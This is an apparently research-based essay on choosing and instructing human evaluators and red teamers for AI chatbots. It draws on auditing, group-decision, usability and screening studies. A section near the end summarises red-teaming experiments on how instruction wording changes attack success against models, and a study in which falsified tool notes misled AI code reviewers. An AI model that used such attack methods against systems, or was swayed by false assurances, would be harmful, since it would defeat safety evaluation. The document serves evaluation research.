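Researchers distinguish trait skepticism, a lasting tendency to be skeptical, from state skepticism, the skepticism someone shows on a particular task. In *The link between trait and state professional skepticism*, Khan and Oczkowski (2021) combined the correlations between the two from many experiments and found no noticeable link on average.

They also found that the correlation was stronger among graduate auditors than among experienced professionals, and weaker when the imaginary client was low-risk. It was also weaker when researchers measured the trait by reversing a trust questionnaire, which conflicts with Quadackers's finding that low trust was the best predictor. A developer therefore can't assume that either kind of scale will work better.

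Some individual experiments are more encouraging. In one by Hurtt and colleagues (2015), described in the IFAC summary, auditors with higher trait skepticism detected more inconsistencies in audit documents. Detecting inconsistencies is close to an evaluator's work, although people can also find more of them by questioning everything more.

Hardies, Janssen and colleagues (2025) also report a more positive result in *Using Field-Based Evidence to Understand the Antecedents to Auditors' Skeptical Actions*. They asked over 600 auditors at six firms about one of their own audits. Trait skepticism was among the most important predictors of skeptical action, along with the firm's professional orientation and the auditor's motivation, intentions and sense of accountability.

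The results probably differ partly because Hardies and colleagues relied on auditors' own reports of what they had done, while in the experiments researchers could see how people responded to a case. People who think of themselves as questioning will say so on a personality scale, and may also remember having asked more questions. That would produce a link between their scores and their reported behaviour even if they had acted like everyone else.

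The experiments have the opposite weakness, because one or two cases reveal little about how someone usually behaves. Random variation in either measure weakens the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the questionnaire × reliability of the behaviour measure)

Suppose the true correlation is 0.4 and the questionnaire's reliability is 0.8. For a rough estimate of the reliability of behaviour, we can use the stability of medical examiners' strictness, which was 0.13 for those who had marked few candidates and 0.60 for those who had marked many. The observed correlation would then be 0.13 in a short test and 0.28 in a long one. Combining many short experiments doesn't solve the problem, because each understates the true correlation.

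The true link may therefore lie between Khan and Oczkowski's average and the impression Hardies and colleagues give. It also seems to depend on a person's other traits. *The Joint Effect of Ethical Idealism and Trait Skepticism* (2021) found that auditors with higher Hurtt scores planned more effective procedures for detecting fraud only if they were also high in ethical idealism, a concern for other people's welfare. The paper suggests that such people are less willing to let a client's questionable conduct pass. Likewise, a skeptical evaluator who doesn't care what happens to a chatbot's users may notice a fault but not report it.

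The link between trait skepticism and skeptical behaviour can also change over a career. The IFAC summary describes a study by Sargent (2015) in which auditors with low or average trait skepticism started out very skeptical of clients' explanations, became less so in mid-career, and then became more skeptical again. Auditors with high trait skepticism started out less skeptical and became steadily more so. Choosing novices by questionnaire could therefore favour people who are less skeptical at first, even if it correctly predicts how they will act ten years later.

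The evidence is also mixed on whether questionnaires work better when more is at stake. Khan and Oczkowski's results suggest that they do. But in another experiment summarised by IFAC, Robinson and colleagues (2015) found that auditors low in trait skepticism responded more strongly to rising risk than those high in it. This would narrow the gap between the two groups when risk is highest.

Beck and colleagues' experiment is still the best direct evidence on how people judge AI output, though its results may reflect readiness to object. A question about AI may be a better predictor of how people check AI output than a question about trust in people, because evaluators will be judging AI.

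### Telling people how skeptical they are

Some international audit firms have used the Hurtt scale in training, telling junior auditors their scores and urging the low scorers to be more skeptical. In *Examining the Impact of Audit Firms' Use of Trait Skepticism Feedback*, Saiewitz, Dodgson and Doxey tested these two steps separately. Participants filled in the scale and, a week later, examined two simulated cases in which a customer's reply did not match the company's record of what the customer owed.

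Hearing their scores led participants to take more skeptical actions, but their judgments were no more accurate. Urging them to be more skeptical made their judgments more accurate without increasing the number of actions. Scores on the scale did not predict how skeptically participants behaved, so the firms may have been giving people inaccurate descriptions of themselves. But with only two cases per person, the experiment could have missed a modest link.

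Telling evaluators that they were chosen for their skepticism might have a similar effect, because they may feel obliged to justify their selection by objecting more. A developer would do better to keep the scores private and ask everyone to do the same job.

### When checking finds nothing

Selecting skeptical people achieves little if their managers discourage skepticism. Brazel, Jackson, Schaefer and Stewart (2016), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, found that supervisors penalised auditors who were appropriately skeptical but did not find a misstatement. An auditor can't know whether a suspicious figure is wrong before following it up. If supervisors reward only the checks that uncover something, auditors learn not to follow up doubtful figures.

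This problem could be worse in AI testing, where most checks may find nothing. If 2% of a chatbot's answers were faulty, a manager who judged each of B's reports by its result would criticise B about 15 times for every report worth praising. Managers could instead ask whether the evaluator had good reason to check, given what the evaluator knew at the time. They should still record the results, because a hundred fruitless checks reveal a lot about an evaluator's judgment, even though one reveals little.

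People with presumptive doubt may also be more likely to leave. In a survey (Cohen and colleagues, 2015; also summarised by IFAC), they felt less suited to auditing and trusted their employers less than others did, which was associated with a stronger intention to quit. Neutral skeptics felt better suited to the job and were less inclined to leave. A developer that recruits a panel of doubters might therefore be left with mostly neutral people a year later.

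### A screening procedure

A developer can use a questionnaire to find candidates, but should test those candidates before relying on them. Suppose questionnaire scores correlate at 0.2 with how well people later detect faults. About 60% of the top quarter of scorers will then detect faults better than the average candidate, compared with 50% of people chosen at random. If the developer instead picks the top quarter from a trial that correlates at 0.6 with later performance, the figure is about 81%. These correlations are illustrative, but a trial that resembles the job will usually predict performance better than questions about attitudes.

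The developer should give the questionnaire well before the trial, among questions on other subjects, so that candidates don't connect the two. ATTARI-12 scores changed little over a month, so a gap of several weeks probably wouldn't make them unreliable, but some candidates would drop out. At the 39% completion rate in Beck and colleagues' experiment, a developer would have to survey about 26 people for ten to complete the trial.

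In the trial, candidates judge seeded faults and sound items that resemble them, under the conditions of a fair test. Candidates for a red team should also spend some time choosing their own questions, because good judgment of other people's conversations doesn't show where someone would look. Suppose four candidates each judge 40 faulty and 40 sound answers:

| Candidate | Attitude to AI | Faults caught | False alarms | d′ | c |
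|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Very skeptical | 34 | 24 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Ben | Skeptical | 24 | 3 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Carla | Neutral | 32 | 8 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Dev | Comfortable | 31 | 6 | 1.8 | 0.1 |

A developer who had only the questionnaire would choose Ana first. She catches the most faults, but she also rejects more than half of the sound answers. Ben calls himself skeptical but wants a lot of evidence before objecting, so he misses 16 faults. Carla and Dev catch almost as many as Ana with far fewer false alarms, but the developer would pass over both.

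With 40 items of each kind, chance could easily shift each d′ by 0.3. The trial gives the developer a good reason to turn Ana down but doesn't establish that Dev is better than Carla or Ben. The developer should set a minimum score and then use attitudes to choose among those who pass. Here it might take Ben, Carla and Dev, and ask Ben to report anything doubtful. Some people will pass the first trial by luck, so those who score near the minimum should take a second one with new items.

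Choosing a mixture this way also fits Beck and colleagues' advice, though they add that developers often don't know which attitudes will matter. A trial helps with that problem too, because it can identify good evaluators even if nobody knows what makes them good.

### Faked answers, skewed panels and health questions

Applicants may give whatever answers they think will get them the job. Stein and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.04) between ATTARI-12 scores and a tendency to give socially desirable answers, but their participants had nothing to gain by lying. If an advertisement asks for AI skeptics, some people will pretend to be skeptical. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants are very skeptical, and one in ten of the other 900 pretends to be. Nearly half of the apparent skeptics would then be pretending. If the advertisement doesn't say what the developer wants, applicants to an AI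 company may instead hide their doubts. The trial is harder to fake, because someone who pretends to be skeptical by rejecting everything also rejects the sound items.

Selecting by attitude can also change the panel's demographics. Stein and colleagues cite earlier research in which concern about AI was more common among women, older people, ethnic minorities and people with less education. Their own 298 US participants showed only a weak link with age (−0.12) and none with gender, so the size of this effect depends on the pool. It would be large among the AI experts in Pew's survey, where women were much less optimistic than men. If a developer started with equal numbers of male and female experts like these and recruited only those who did not expect AI to affect the country positively, 63% of the panel would be women.

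This can unfairly exclude people, and it makes the panel's findings harder to interpret. If the panel reported more harmful images, the cause might be its members' skepticism or their gender, since women generally gave higher harm scores in Wang and colleagues' study. Separate cut-offs for men and women would balance the panel, but US law forbids employers from using different cut-offs by sex or race on employment tests, so recruiting from a wider range of places is safer.

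Skepticism can come with other traits. Novotny and colleagues found that people with more favourable attitudes to AI also had greater digital competency, so a panel of skeptics may be less skilled with computers. Stein and colleagues found that dislike of AI correlated with a readiness to believe in conspiracies (a correlation of 0.22). Schepman and Rodway found that people who distrusted corporations had more negative attitudes to AI. Such people may object to the company that made a chatbot without being better at judging its answers.

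Questions about unease can reveal something about a candidate's health. Among 38 Japanese students whom Nomura and colleagues asked to talk to a robot, negative attitudes to dealing with robots correlated at 0.67 with how anxious they felt just beforehand. Attitudes to emotional robots (−0.01) and to robots' influence on society (0.06) had almost no correlation with that anxiety. These figures are rough because the group was small, but they suggest that a developer can ask about humanlike machines without measuring anxiety. *Artificial Intelligence Attitudes Inventory (AIAI)* similarly found that attitudes to AI were only weakly related to psychological distress.

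A developer has little reason to ask about anxiety itself, because general anxiety predicted unease with androids only weakly at best and did not predict lie detection. Asking could also be illegal. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act generally bars employers from asking about disabilities before making a job offer, and the ban can cover psychological tests that might reveal a disorder. If the work involves disturbing material, the developer can describe it to all candidates and let them decline without giving a reason.

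## Can instructions or assigned roles replace selection?

Telling ordinary evaluators to be critical takes almost no effort, while finding genuine skeptics takes a questionnaire and at least one trial. If the instruction works as well, a developer has no reason to recruit evaluators for their disposition. Research on group decisions, software reviews and simulated attacks suggests that instructions can change where people look and what they report, but that an assigned critic has less influence than someone who really disagrees.

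### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against a group's preferred view. The name comes from the Catholic Church, which in 1587 began assigning someone to argue against each candidate for sainthood. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes two experiments on the practice in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

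In the first, participants in groups of four chose how much compensation to award in a personal injury case. They sat behind partitions and communicated only by computer, so the researchers could replace the other members' messages with scripted ones. Each participant learned that two others also favoured a low award. The remaining member either agreed, sincerely argued for a high award, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked them to play devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used the same arguments.

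Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts defending their original position.

The second experiment used a management problem to compare a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned arguments, and one known to believe them. Only the sincere dissenter significantly affected the number or quality of solutions that participants later suggested. The devil's advocate who believed the arguments did not, despite differing from the sincere dissenter only in having been asked to make them. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone playing a part because they can't hope to change that person's mind.

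Because the arguments were scripted, these experiments show how an audience responds to a critic, but not whether a real skeptic would find more to criticise. They are most relevant when a developer is deciding whether to act on a report. Managers may discount a complaint from someone they told to complain. A red teamer can reduce this problem by supplying a prompt that reproduces the fault, so that managers can check it without having to trust the red teamer. An evaluator who reports only that a model's tone feels wrong has no such proof.

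A group's search for evidence is closer to an evaluator's work. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) studied this search in 67 three-person groups of employees and managers. In some groups, all three members had privately chosen the same option beforehand, while in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer, and real disagreement prevented this better than a devil's advocate did. The difference seemed to depend partly on confidence. A comfortable evaluator who is told to find fault may likewise remain confident that the system works and stop searching early.

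Differences in temperament may not be enough to make a group search more evenly. In two related experiments, groups did so when their members preferred different options, but not when they differed only in personality or gender. A panel that mixes skeptical and comfortable people may therefore benefit only if its members disagree about the system they are testing.

### An assigned critic is still better than none

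Other research has found benefits from using a devil's advocate. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) report that the technique reduced groups' preference for supporting information, though less than genuine dissent did. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 summary of research in which people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not.

Roberto (2012) describes an experiment in which groups tried to solve a murder mystery. In some groups, the researchers asked one member to question assumptions and probe the others' reasoning. These groups did much better than the rest. A mystery has a correct answer, so this result is better evidence of improved judgment than a longer list of thoughts or solutions would be. However, the experiment had no groups with a real dissenter.

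Assigned and real dissent may also work best together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt and Frey, 2008), groups of three repeatedly divided money between two alternatives, to test whether they would keep backing a losing choice. Groups did this less when their members had disagreed at the start and they also used a devil's advocate. The assigned role may have given the disagreement a regular place in the discussion, so that the majority could not ignore it.

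Devil's advocates may be ineffective partly because they don't try very hard. Business Standard's *Book Extract* points out that they have little to gain by pressing an unpopular argument, so they often let the majority refute them. It recommends giving roles to people who have different knowledge or perspectives instead. A more demanding assignment could also help. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes a company that, after choosing a stock to buy, requires someone to spend several days writing a memo on why the choice is wrong and then answer questions about it. Nemeth considers this close to authentic dissent, but the example doesn't show whether the memos improved the company's decisions.

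### Reading as a tester, a designer or a user

Software engineers have tried assigning viewpoints instead of attitudes. They often review a written description of what a program should do before anyone writes the program, because mistakes are cheaper to correct then. In *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, Basili, Green and colleagues tested whether reviewers find more mistakes when each reads from the viewpoint of a different person who will use the document.

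The method gives each reviewer a role and something to produce. A reviewer with the tester's viewpoint writes a test for each requirement and checks whether the document contains enough information to do so. One with the designer's viewpoint sketches a design, and one with the user's viewpoint drafts a manual. An evaluator could check the chatbot's reply about an eviction similarly by writing down what the tenant should do on each day of the coming month. The missing filing deadline would then leave a gap in the calendar that even someone who likes chatbots and knows little about housing law would notice.

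Basili and colleagues ran a pilot with 12 professional software developers at NASA and a main experiment with 14 others. The developers reviewed documents containing deliberately planted mistakes, first by their usual method and then, after training, each from one assigned viewpoint. The researchers later grouped the reviewers into hypothetical teams of three, one from each viewpoint, and calculated the share of mistakes that at least one member had found.

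| Experiment and type of document | Teams using their usual method | Teams with assigned viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, general software | 44% | 53% |
| Pilot, NASA software | 30% | 31% |
| Main experiment, general software | 48% | 62% |
| Main experiment, NASA software | 79% | 85% |

Both differences were statistically significant in the main experiment, but neither was significant by the usual standard in the pilot. Everyone used the assigned viewpoint second, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Basili and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not separate the effect of practice from the effect of the viewpoint.

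The larger improvement also doesn't show that the viewpoints complemented one another. In the main experiment, individual reviewers found 25% of the mistakes in the general documents by their usual method and 32% from an assigned viewpoint. If three reviewers miss mistakes independently, that increase would raise their team's score by about 12 percentage points. Team scores actually rose by 14 points, so nearly all of the gain could have come from each person reading more carefully.

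Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000), in *Are the Perspectives Really Different?*, tested the assumption that different viewpoints reveal different mistakes. They assigned ten students to each of three viewpoints and had half of each group read one document and half another. The viewpoints did not differ significantly in how many mistakes students found, how quickly they found them, or which ones they found. Across the two documents, students found 48 of the 59 known mistakes. Of those 48, 20 were found by students from all three viewpoints and only 8 by students from just one.

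Regnell and colleagues warn that the count of overlapping mistakes depends heavily on the number of readers. With only five students per viewpoint on each document, a single student could move a mistake from one category to another. But the researchers' simulations suggested that the experiment was large enough to detect fairly small differences between viewpoints.

Regnell and colleagues also summarise nine earlier experiments, which had mixed results. In one, reviewers told to look for particular kinds of mistake found more of those kinds and no fewer of the others. A repetition with 18 professional developers confirmed this, but another with 30 students did not. In an experiment with 66 students, instructions to review from a particular viewpoint helped those with low or medium experience but made no significant difference for the most experienced. Instructions may therefore partly make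 up for missing expertise but add little for people who already have it.

This research gives developers a fairly good reason to try structured instructions before recruiting skeptics, because a calendar or a set of test cases makes people examine parts of an answer that they might otherwise skim. The research gives much less reason to expect that a person told to read as a skeptic will find different faults from one told to read as a customer. None of the reviewers were chosen for their disposition, so the experiments can't show what a real skeptic would have added.

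### What instructions do to simulated red teamers

Instructions could matter more for red teamers, who write their own questions. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 using people and 190 using automated attackers. The instructions ranged from a general request to make an AI system behave badly to detailed lists of risks with definitions and worked examples. Exercises meant to test the same system for the same harm could give their red teamers almost entirely different instructions.

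The researchers then tested the effect of instructions while keeping everything else the same. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises with people and had a language model rewrite each set to name a physical, psychological or autonomy-related harm in broad, intermediate or specific terms, producing 45 versions. One AI attacker wrote 100 prompts for each version and used each prompt against five AI models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Another AI model judged the 20,812 results that were usable after technical failures.

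Attacks succeeded more often when instructions included examples of harmful behaviour (22%, against 14% without) and less often when they formally defined the harm (15%, against 19% without). Short and long instructions both worked better than medium-length ones. Naming a harm in broad or very specific terms also worked better overall than naming it in intermediate terms, but this varied by subject. The most specific instructions worked best for psychological harm and worst for physical harm, where naming a dangerous substance could prompt a well-guarded model to refuse.

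The subject named in the instructions affected the odds of a successful attack nearly as much as the choice of model to attack. A typical change of subject altered those odds by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a change of model. A developer whose red team finds few faults may therefore have a safe model, or may have assigned the team the wrong subjects.

The findings about examples and definitions are weaker than one would expect from the number of attacks. Feffer and colleagues deliberately varied the subject and how specifically the instructions named it, but they did not assign length, examples or definitions at random. The rewritten versions kept the originals' examples and definitions, so those comparisons depend on only five sets of instructions, which also differed in other ways. A higher success rate also doesn't mean that attackers found more kinds of fault, because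 an attacker can succeed repeatedly with the same trick. Some people in Anthropic's exercise did much the same by asking for one insult after another.

All the simulated red teamers were AI agents, so the study provides only indirect evidence about human disposition. The attacker brought no worries of its own to the task and produced as many prompts as the researchers requested. A person may ignore a tedious instruction, pursue a suspicion the instructions don't mention, or give up after an hour of good answers. The results do show that anyone comparing skeptical and comfortable red teamers must give both groups identical instructions, or the effect of different wording could be mistaken for an effect of disposition.

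### Urging people to doubt

Telling people what to examine is different from just making them more suspicious. But even quite specific training can increase suspicion, as games meant to protect people from misinformation show. In *Bad News*, players play the role of someone spreading misinformation and learn six techniques, including emotional language, impersonation and conspiracy theories. Players rated false headlines as less reliable afterwards, and early studies concluded from this that the game worked.

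*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. The reanalysis used ratings of true and false headlines at every point on the scale to measure sensitivity separately from readiness to object. When the true and false headlines were comparable, players became more inclined to call all of them false but no better at telling them apart.

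*Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, by Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, lists results from these and later experiments. In one with 1,216 participants, the tendency to call headlines false rose by 0.37 standard deviations, while the ability to tell true from false rose by only 0.02.

Two results in the 2023 reanalysis seemed to show a real improvement. In one study, the true headlines were so well known that participants rated them as almost completely reliable before playing, so those ratings had little room to change as they normally would. In the other, 1,002 people in India became clearly better at telling true headlines from false ones, but everyone saw the same set before the game and the same new set afterwards, and the second set may just have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated this study with 150 people of Indian nationality and reversed the order of the sets for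 about half of them. They found no significant change in discrimination or general doubt. Among participants who saw the sets in the original order, doubt increased but discrimination did not improve significantly.

Practice with feedback may do more than a warning. *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* added such exercises to games that train people to spot misinformation. In one experiment with 2,558 people, those who did the exercises after playing *Bad News* improved slightly at telling true headlines from false ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), while those who only played the game did not. General doubt also rose less with the exercises. The improvement is too small to make much practical difference, and *Inoculation Theory As A Design Approach To Game-Based Misinformation Interventions* notes that researchers still disagree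 about how well such games work.

A developer who tells evaluators to distrust everything the chatbot says should therefore expect more reports, many of them about sound answers. It would probably help more to show evaluators pairs of real and invented citations, let them judge each one, and then tell them which were real. This could teach them what an invented citation looks like, which a general warning doesn't.

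### Can an AI judge be told to be skeptical?

Developers now use AI models for much of their evaluation, and they can change a model's instructions far more easily than a person's attitudes. A prompt could tell the model to act as a demanding critic or to assume that every claim is wrong until it has checked it. As with people, such instructions might only make the model object more often, without finding more real problems.

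In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested skeptical instructions, though not skeptical personas, on AI models that looked for security flaws in code. They used 916 pairs of functions, each with a flawed version and a corrected one. For some functions, the models also received notes from an analysis tool. The researchers had falsified some of these notes to claim either that a missing safety check was present (a false assurance) or that an existing check was missing (a false alarm).

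False assurances lowered the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it. The models were already skeptical of claims that the code was flawed, but much less skeptical of claims that it was sound, so a general instruction to object more might not have corrected their trust in false assurances.

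The researchers tried several ways of making the models less trusting. The most successful instruction presented the tool's assurances as claims to verify. It raised accuracy by 18 points on the functions used to develop it, but the improvement did not replicate on new functions. It worked better to have the model check each assurance against the code in a separate step, then show it which ones had proved false. In a test on 300 new pairs, this raised accuracy by 12 points when the assurances were false and did not lower it when they were true. The gain for a second model was about half as large and not statistically significant.

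Accuracy is a reasonable measure here because half the functions were sound, so a model that objected to everything would have scored only 50%. The results suggest that making a model carry out a check is more dependable than telling it to be doubtful. Asking a model to reconsider without a proper check can even make its verdicts worse. In a preliminary test with 30 pairs, Liu and Gao asked a model to reconsider its verdicts in light of the tool's concerns. It changed seven, and five of those changes turned correct approvals into false alarms. They also cite research in which descriptions of the task, the code's author or earlier verdicts affected models' willingness to report a flaw more than their ability to recognise one.

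A skeptical persona might do better than these instructions. A developer can easily test this by having the same model judge the same set of sound and deliberately flawed outputs with and without the persona. If the judge scores outputs from 1 to 10, the developer should also compare the persona with changing the score at which an output counts as faulty.

### What a role can and can't supply

An assigned role gives people permission to object, which could help human evaluators who notice a problem but consider it too vague or too personal to report. In Kim and colleagues' exercise on prejudice against regional graduates, many participants set their discomfort aside because they thought they should be objective. A developer could have asked them to record every reply that made them uncomfortable and decide separately whether it broke a rule. This would have captured some of the observations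 they left out, without changing anyone's attitude to AI.

An assigned role can also direct evaluators to a particular problem, but only one that its writer has already thought of. For example, a developer who worries about emotional dependence can tell comfortable evaluators to pretend to be lonely. If nobody at the company has that worry, nobody will write that instruction, but an uneasy evaluator might still raise the subject. Such prior concerns are probably the main thing that recruiting uneasy evaluators could add to good instructions.

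Persistence is harder to assign. The devil's advocates in Nemeth's experiments followed scripts, and Feffer and colleagues' attackers produced a fixed number of prompts, so neither study could show who would keep looking for problems after a series of good answers. Pay and working conditions also affect persistence. An evaluator who is comfortable with AI and has several paid days to look for problems in a model may search longer than a skeptic who has 20 minutes.

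A researcher could test whether selection adds anything beyond instructions by recruiting skeptical and comfortable people who do equally well on a trial task, then giving half of each group neutral instructions and the other half a structured critical role. Everyone would first judge the same set of outputs, some sound and some with planted faults. They would then question a chatbot freely for as long as they liked, paid by the hour up to a generous limit. If comfortable people with the critical role matched the skeptics on both tasks, the developer would not need to pay to recruit skeptics. If they matched the skeptics on the supplied outputs but stopped questioning the chatbot sooner or never raised certain subjects with it, the developer would have a reason to recruit skeptics for red teaming and use instructions for everyone else.

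## How many skeptics does a panel need, and what should be done with a report only one person makes?

A developer who wants a few skeptical or uneasy people on a panel must decide how many to recruit and what to do when one of them reports a problem that nobody else noticed. Research on usability testing shows that evaluators often report things nobody else does, even when they weren't chosen for their attitudes, so such a report isn't necessarily a result of the person's temperament.

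### The evaluator effect

In a usability test, people try to use a product while evaluators watch for the points where they get stuck. Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998), in *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, had four evaluators separately analyse recordings of the same four sessions. Between them they found 93 problems, of which 20% were found by all four and 46% were each found by only one evaluator.

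The evaluators agreed more about severe problems, but not completely. *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests* (1998), a second paper on the same recordings, reports that 41% of the severe problems appeared on all four evaluators' lists and 22% on only one. Each evaluator also chose the ten problems they considered most severe, and no problem appeared in all four top tens.

Experienced professionals report different problems too. In *What you get is what you see*, Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen (2014) had nine professionals analyse one set of recordings and ten analyse another. On average, each person reported about a third of the problems their group found, and 40% to 50% of those that at least one person rated critical or serious.

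These percentages depend on how researchers decide whether two evaluators have described the same problem. If one writes that the seat fees are unclear and another that the total price comes as a surprise, a researcher can count one problem found by both people or two problems found by one person each. In 2008, Hornbæk and Frøkjær compared how 50 novices and ten experts matched the same set of problems. The novices and experts disagreed fundamentally about which problems were similar, and Hornbæk and Frøkjær doubt that a single correct matching exists. Some of the evaluator effect may therefore come from how researchers match reports.

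*Is What You See What You Get?*, by Sauro, Atkins and colleagues, describes a more recent repetition in which four researchers separately watched 16 recordings of people booking a flight. After merging duplicates, they had 61 items, 41 of which only one researcher had reported. They judged 23 of these to be suggestions or harmless observations. A developer who ignored every lone report would have discarded those 23, but also 18 of the 38 real problems.

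None of these studies selected evaluators by disposition. If ordinary evaluators produce this many lone reports, a developer can't assume that a report made only by the panel's skeptic comes from skepticism. The developer also can't credit skepticism with every extra problem the skeptic finds, because another comfortable evaluator would probably have found some new problems too.

### What the first uneasy evaluator adds

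Developers have no established mixture to copy. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* reports that researchers who use people to judge red-teaming results lack common standards for selecting them. But a simple formula shows what would have to be true for a mixed panel to help. If evaluators miss faults independently, the chance that at least one of them catches a given fault is:

P = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

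Here pᵢ is the chance that evaluator i catches the fault. The symbol ∏ means multiplying every evaluator's chance of missing the fault, which gives the chance that they all miss it.

Suppose a comfortable evaluator has a 0.30 chance of catching a functional fault, such as a wrong figure, and a 0.05 chance of catching a social one, such as flattery. For an uneasy evaluator, these chances are reversed. Catching a fault means describing it, so someone who objects to a flattering reply because of its spelling has not caught the flattery.

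| Panel of six | Functional faults caught | Social faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| Six comfortable | 88% | 26% |
| Five comfortable, one uneasy | 84% | 46% |
| Four comfortable, two uneasy | 78% | 60% |
| Three comfortable, three uneasy | 71% | 71% |

The first uneasy member raises the panel's detection rate for social faults by nearly 20 percentage points and lowers it for functional faults by 4. The third raises the rate for social faults by about 11 points, because the first two have already caught many of the faults the third would catch, and lowers the rate for functional faults by 8.

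Even the first replacement isn't always worthwhile. If all faults are equally serious and fewer than about 18% of them are social, the six comfortable evaluators find more in total than the mixed panel. A developer who already has good automated tests for functional faults may still prefer the mixed panel, since those tests can catch the functional faults it misses.

These detection rates are invented, and the evidence that uneasy people are better at catching social faults is weak. If they are no better than comfortable evaluators, every panel in the table catches 88% of functional faults and 26% of social ones, and recruiting them gains the developer nothing. If an uneasy evaluator has a 10% chance of catching a social fault instead of 30%, the first one raises the panel's rate only from 26% to 30%.

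### When everyone misses the same faults

The formula also overestimates how many faults a panel will catch if some faults are hard for everyone. Suppose half of the social faults are impossible for anyone on the panel to spot, while each person is twice as likely as before to spot each of the others. Everyone's average detection rate stays the same, but the panel with three uneasy members now catches 48% of social faults instead of 71%. The first uneasy member still raises the rate from 23% to 38%, but the third adds only 3 points.

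Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, prove the general result. For two evaluators who work separately and use the same method:

chance that both miss a fault = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate across faults

The variance is zero only if all faults are equally hard to find. Otherwise, if one evaluator misses a fault, that suggests the fault is hard to find, and a second evaluator using the same method will probably miss it too.

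When two evaluators use different methods, the covariance of the methods' miss rates replaces the variance. The covariance is negative if the faults that are hard for one method to find tend to be easy for the other. The pair then misses fewer faults than the formula for independent evaluators predicts.

Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on railway signalling software. Researchers planted eight faults in each of two programs, then had 27 students look for them by reading the code and 36 by testing what the programs did. On average, a reader missed 43% of the faults. If misses were independent, two readers would both miss about 18%, but the calculated figure was 24.4% because some faults were harder to find than others. The figure was 30.6% for two testers and 18.9% for a reader and a tester, even though testers did worse than readers on average.

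Those students differed in their training and method, not in disposition. Skeptical or uneasy evaluators would help in the same way only if they were good at finding the faults that comfortable evaluators find hard to detect. A developer can check this by using seeded faults and measuring how often each group misses each one. If both groups miss the same faults, a mixed panel has little advantage over a uniform one, and the developer might do better to add a different method, such as reading saved conversations instead of holding new ones.

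Until someone makes that comparison, two skeptical or uneasy members out of six would be a reasonable trial. The second adds less than the first, but a developer with only one can't tell the effects of disposition from that person's individual habits. Two are still too few to show what skeptics in general would find.

### How a vote can discard the faults

The benefit of a mixed panel can disappear when a developer combines the panel's reports. In the panel with three uneasy members, about 60% of the social faults caught are reported by only one person. The table shows what happens if the developer acts only when a minimum number of evaluators object, assuming each evaluator mistakenly objects to 10% of sound items.

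| Reports needed, out of six | Social faults that qualify | Sound items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One | 71% | 47% |
| Two | 28% | 11% |
| Four | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Requiring four reports makes the uneasy members almost useless. For a social fault to count, all three would usually have to report it, and a comfortable colleague would have to catch it independently. In the rare remaining cases, two or three comfortable evaluators would have to catch it. A developer who uses this rule might wrongly conclude that disposition makes no difference, because the rule discards nearly everything the uneasy members find.

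If a single report is enough to flag an item, the panel flags nearly half of all sound items. In a set of 1,000 answers, 20 of them faulty, it would flag about 14 of the faulty ones and 459 of the sound ones.

Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019), in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, show why a majority is often the wrong requirement. The share of votes needed to flag an item should be higher than the rate at which individuals object to sound items and lower than the rate at which they catch faulty ones. A large enough group will then usually flag faulty items and pass sound ones. A majority requirement falls in that range only if individuals catch more than half of the faults and object to fewer than half of the sound items.

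Members of the mixed panel catch social faults 17.5% of the time on average, so the share of members who must report a fault before it counts should be between 10% and 17.5%. With 60 evaluators, a developer could require between seven and ten reports. With six, the developer can require only one, which still leaves hundreds of false alarms. A small panel therefore needs a way to check lone reports, because no voting rule will separate the correct ones from the false alarms.

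### One report can start a check

Norway's national breast cancer screening programme shows how this can work on a large scale. Two radiologists independently score each mammogram. If either sees a possible abnormality, they discuss it and decide whether to call the woman back for more tests. One radiologist can therefore force a discussion but can't order more tests alone.

Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022) analysed breast screening results for 487,118 women in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*. In about 36,000 cases, only one of the two radiologists flagged the mammogram. After discussion, the radiologists dismissed three quarters of these cases, and tests on the remaining women found 697 cancers. About 2% of lone flags led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 16% of cases that both radiologists had flagged. But lone flags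 accounted for 23% of the cancers that screening found, and a rule requiring both radiologists to flag a mammogram would have missed those cancers.

Women whose flagged mammograms the radiologists dismissed after discussion had 2.4 times the odds of a cancer diagnosis before the next screening, compared with women whom neither radiologist had flagged. Still, fewer than 1% of the dismissed women were diagnosed in that period, so calling all of them back would have meant many more tests.

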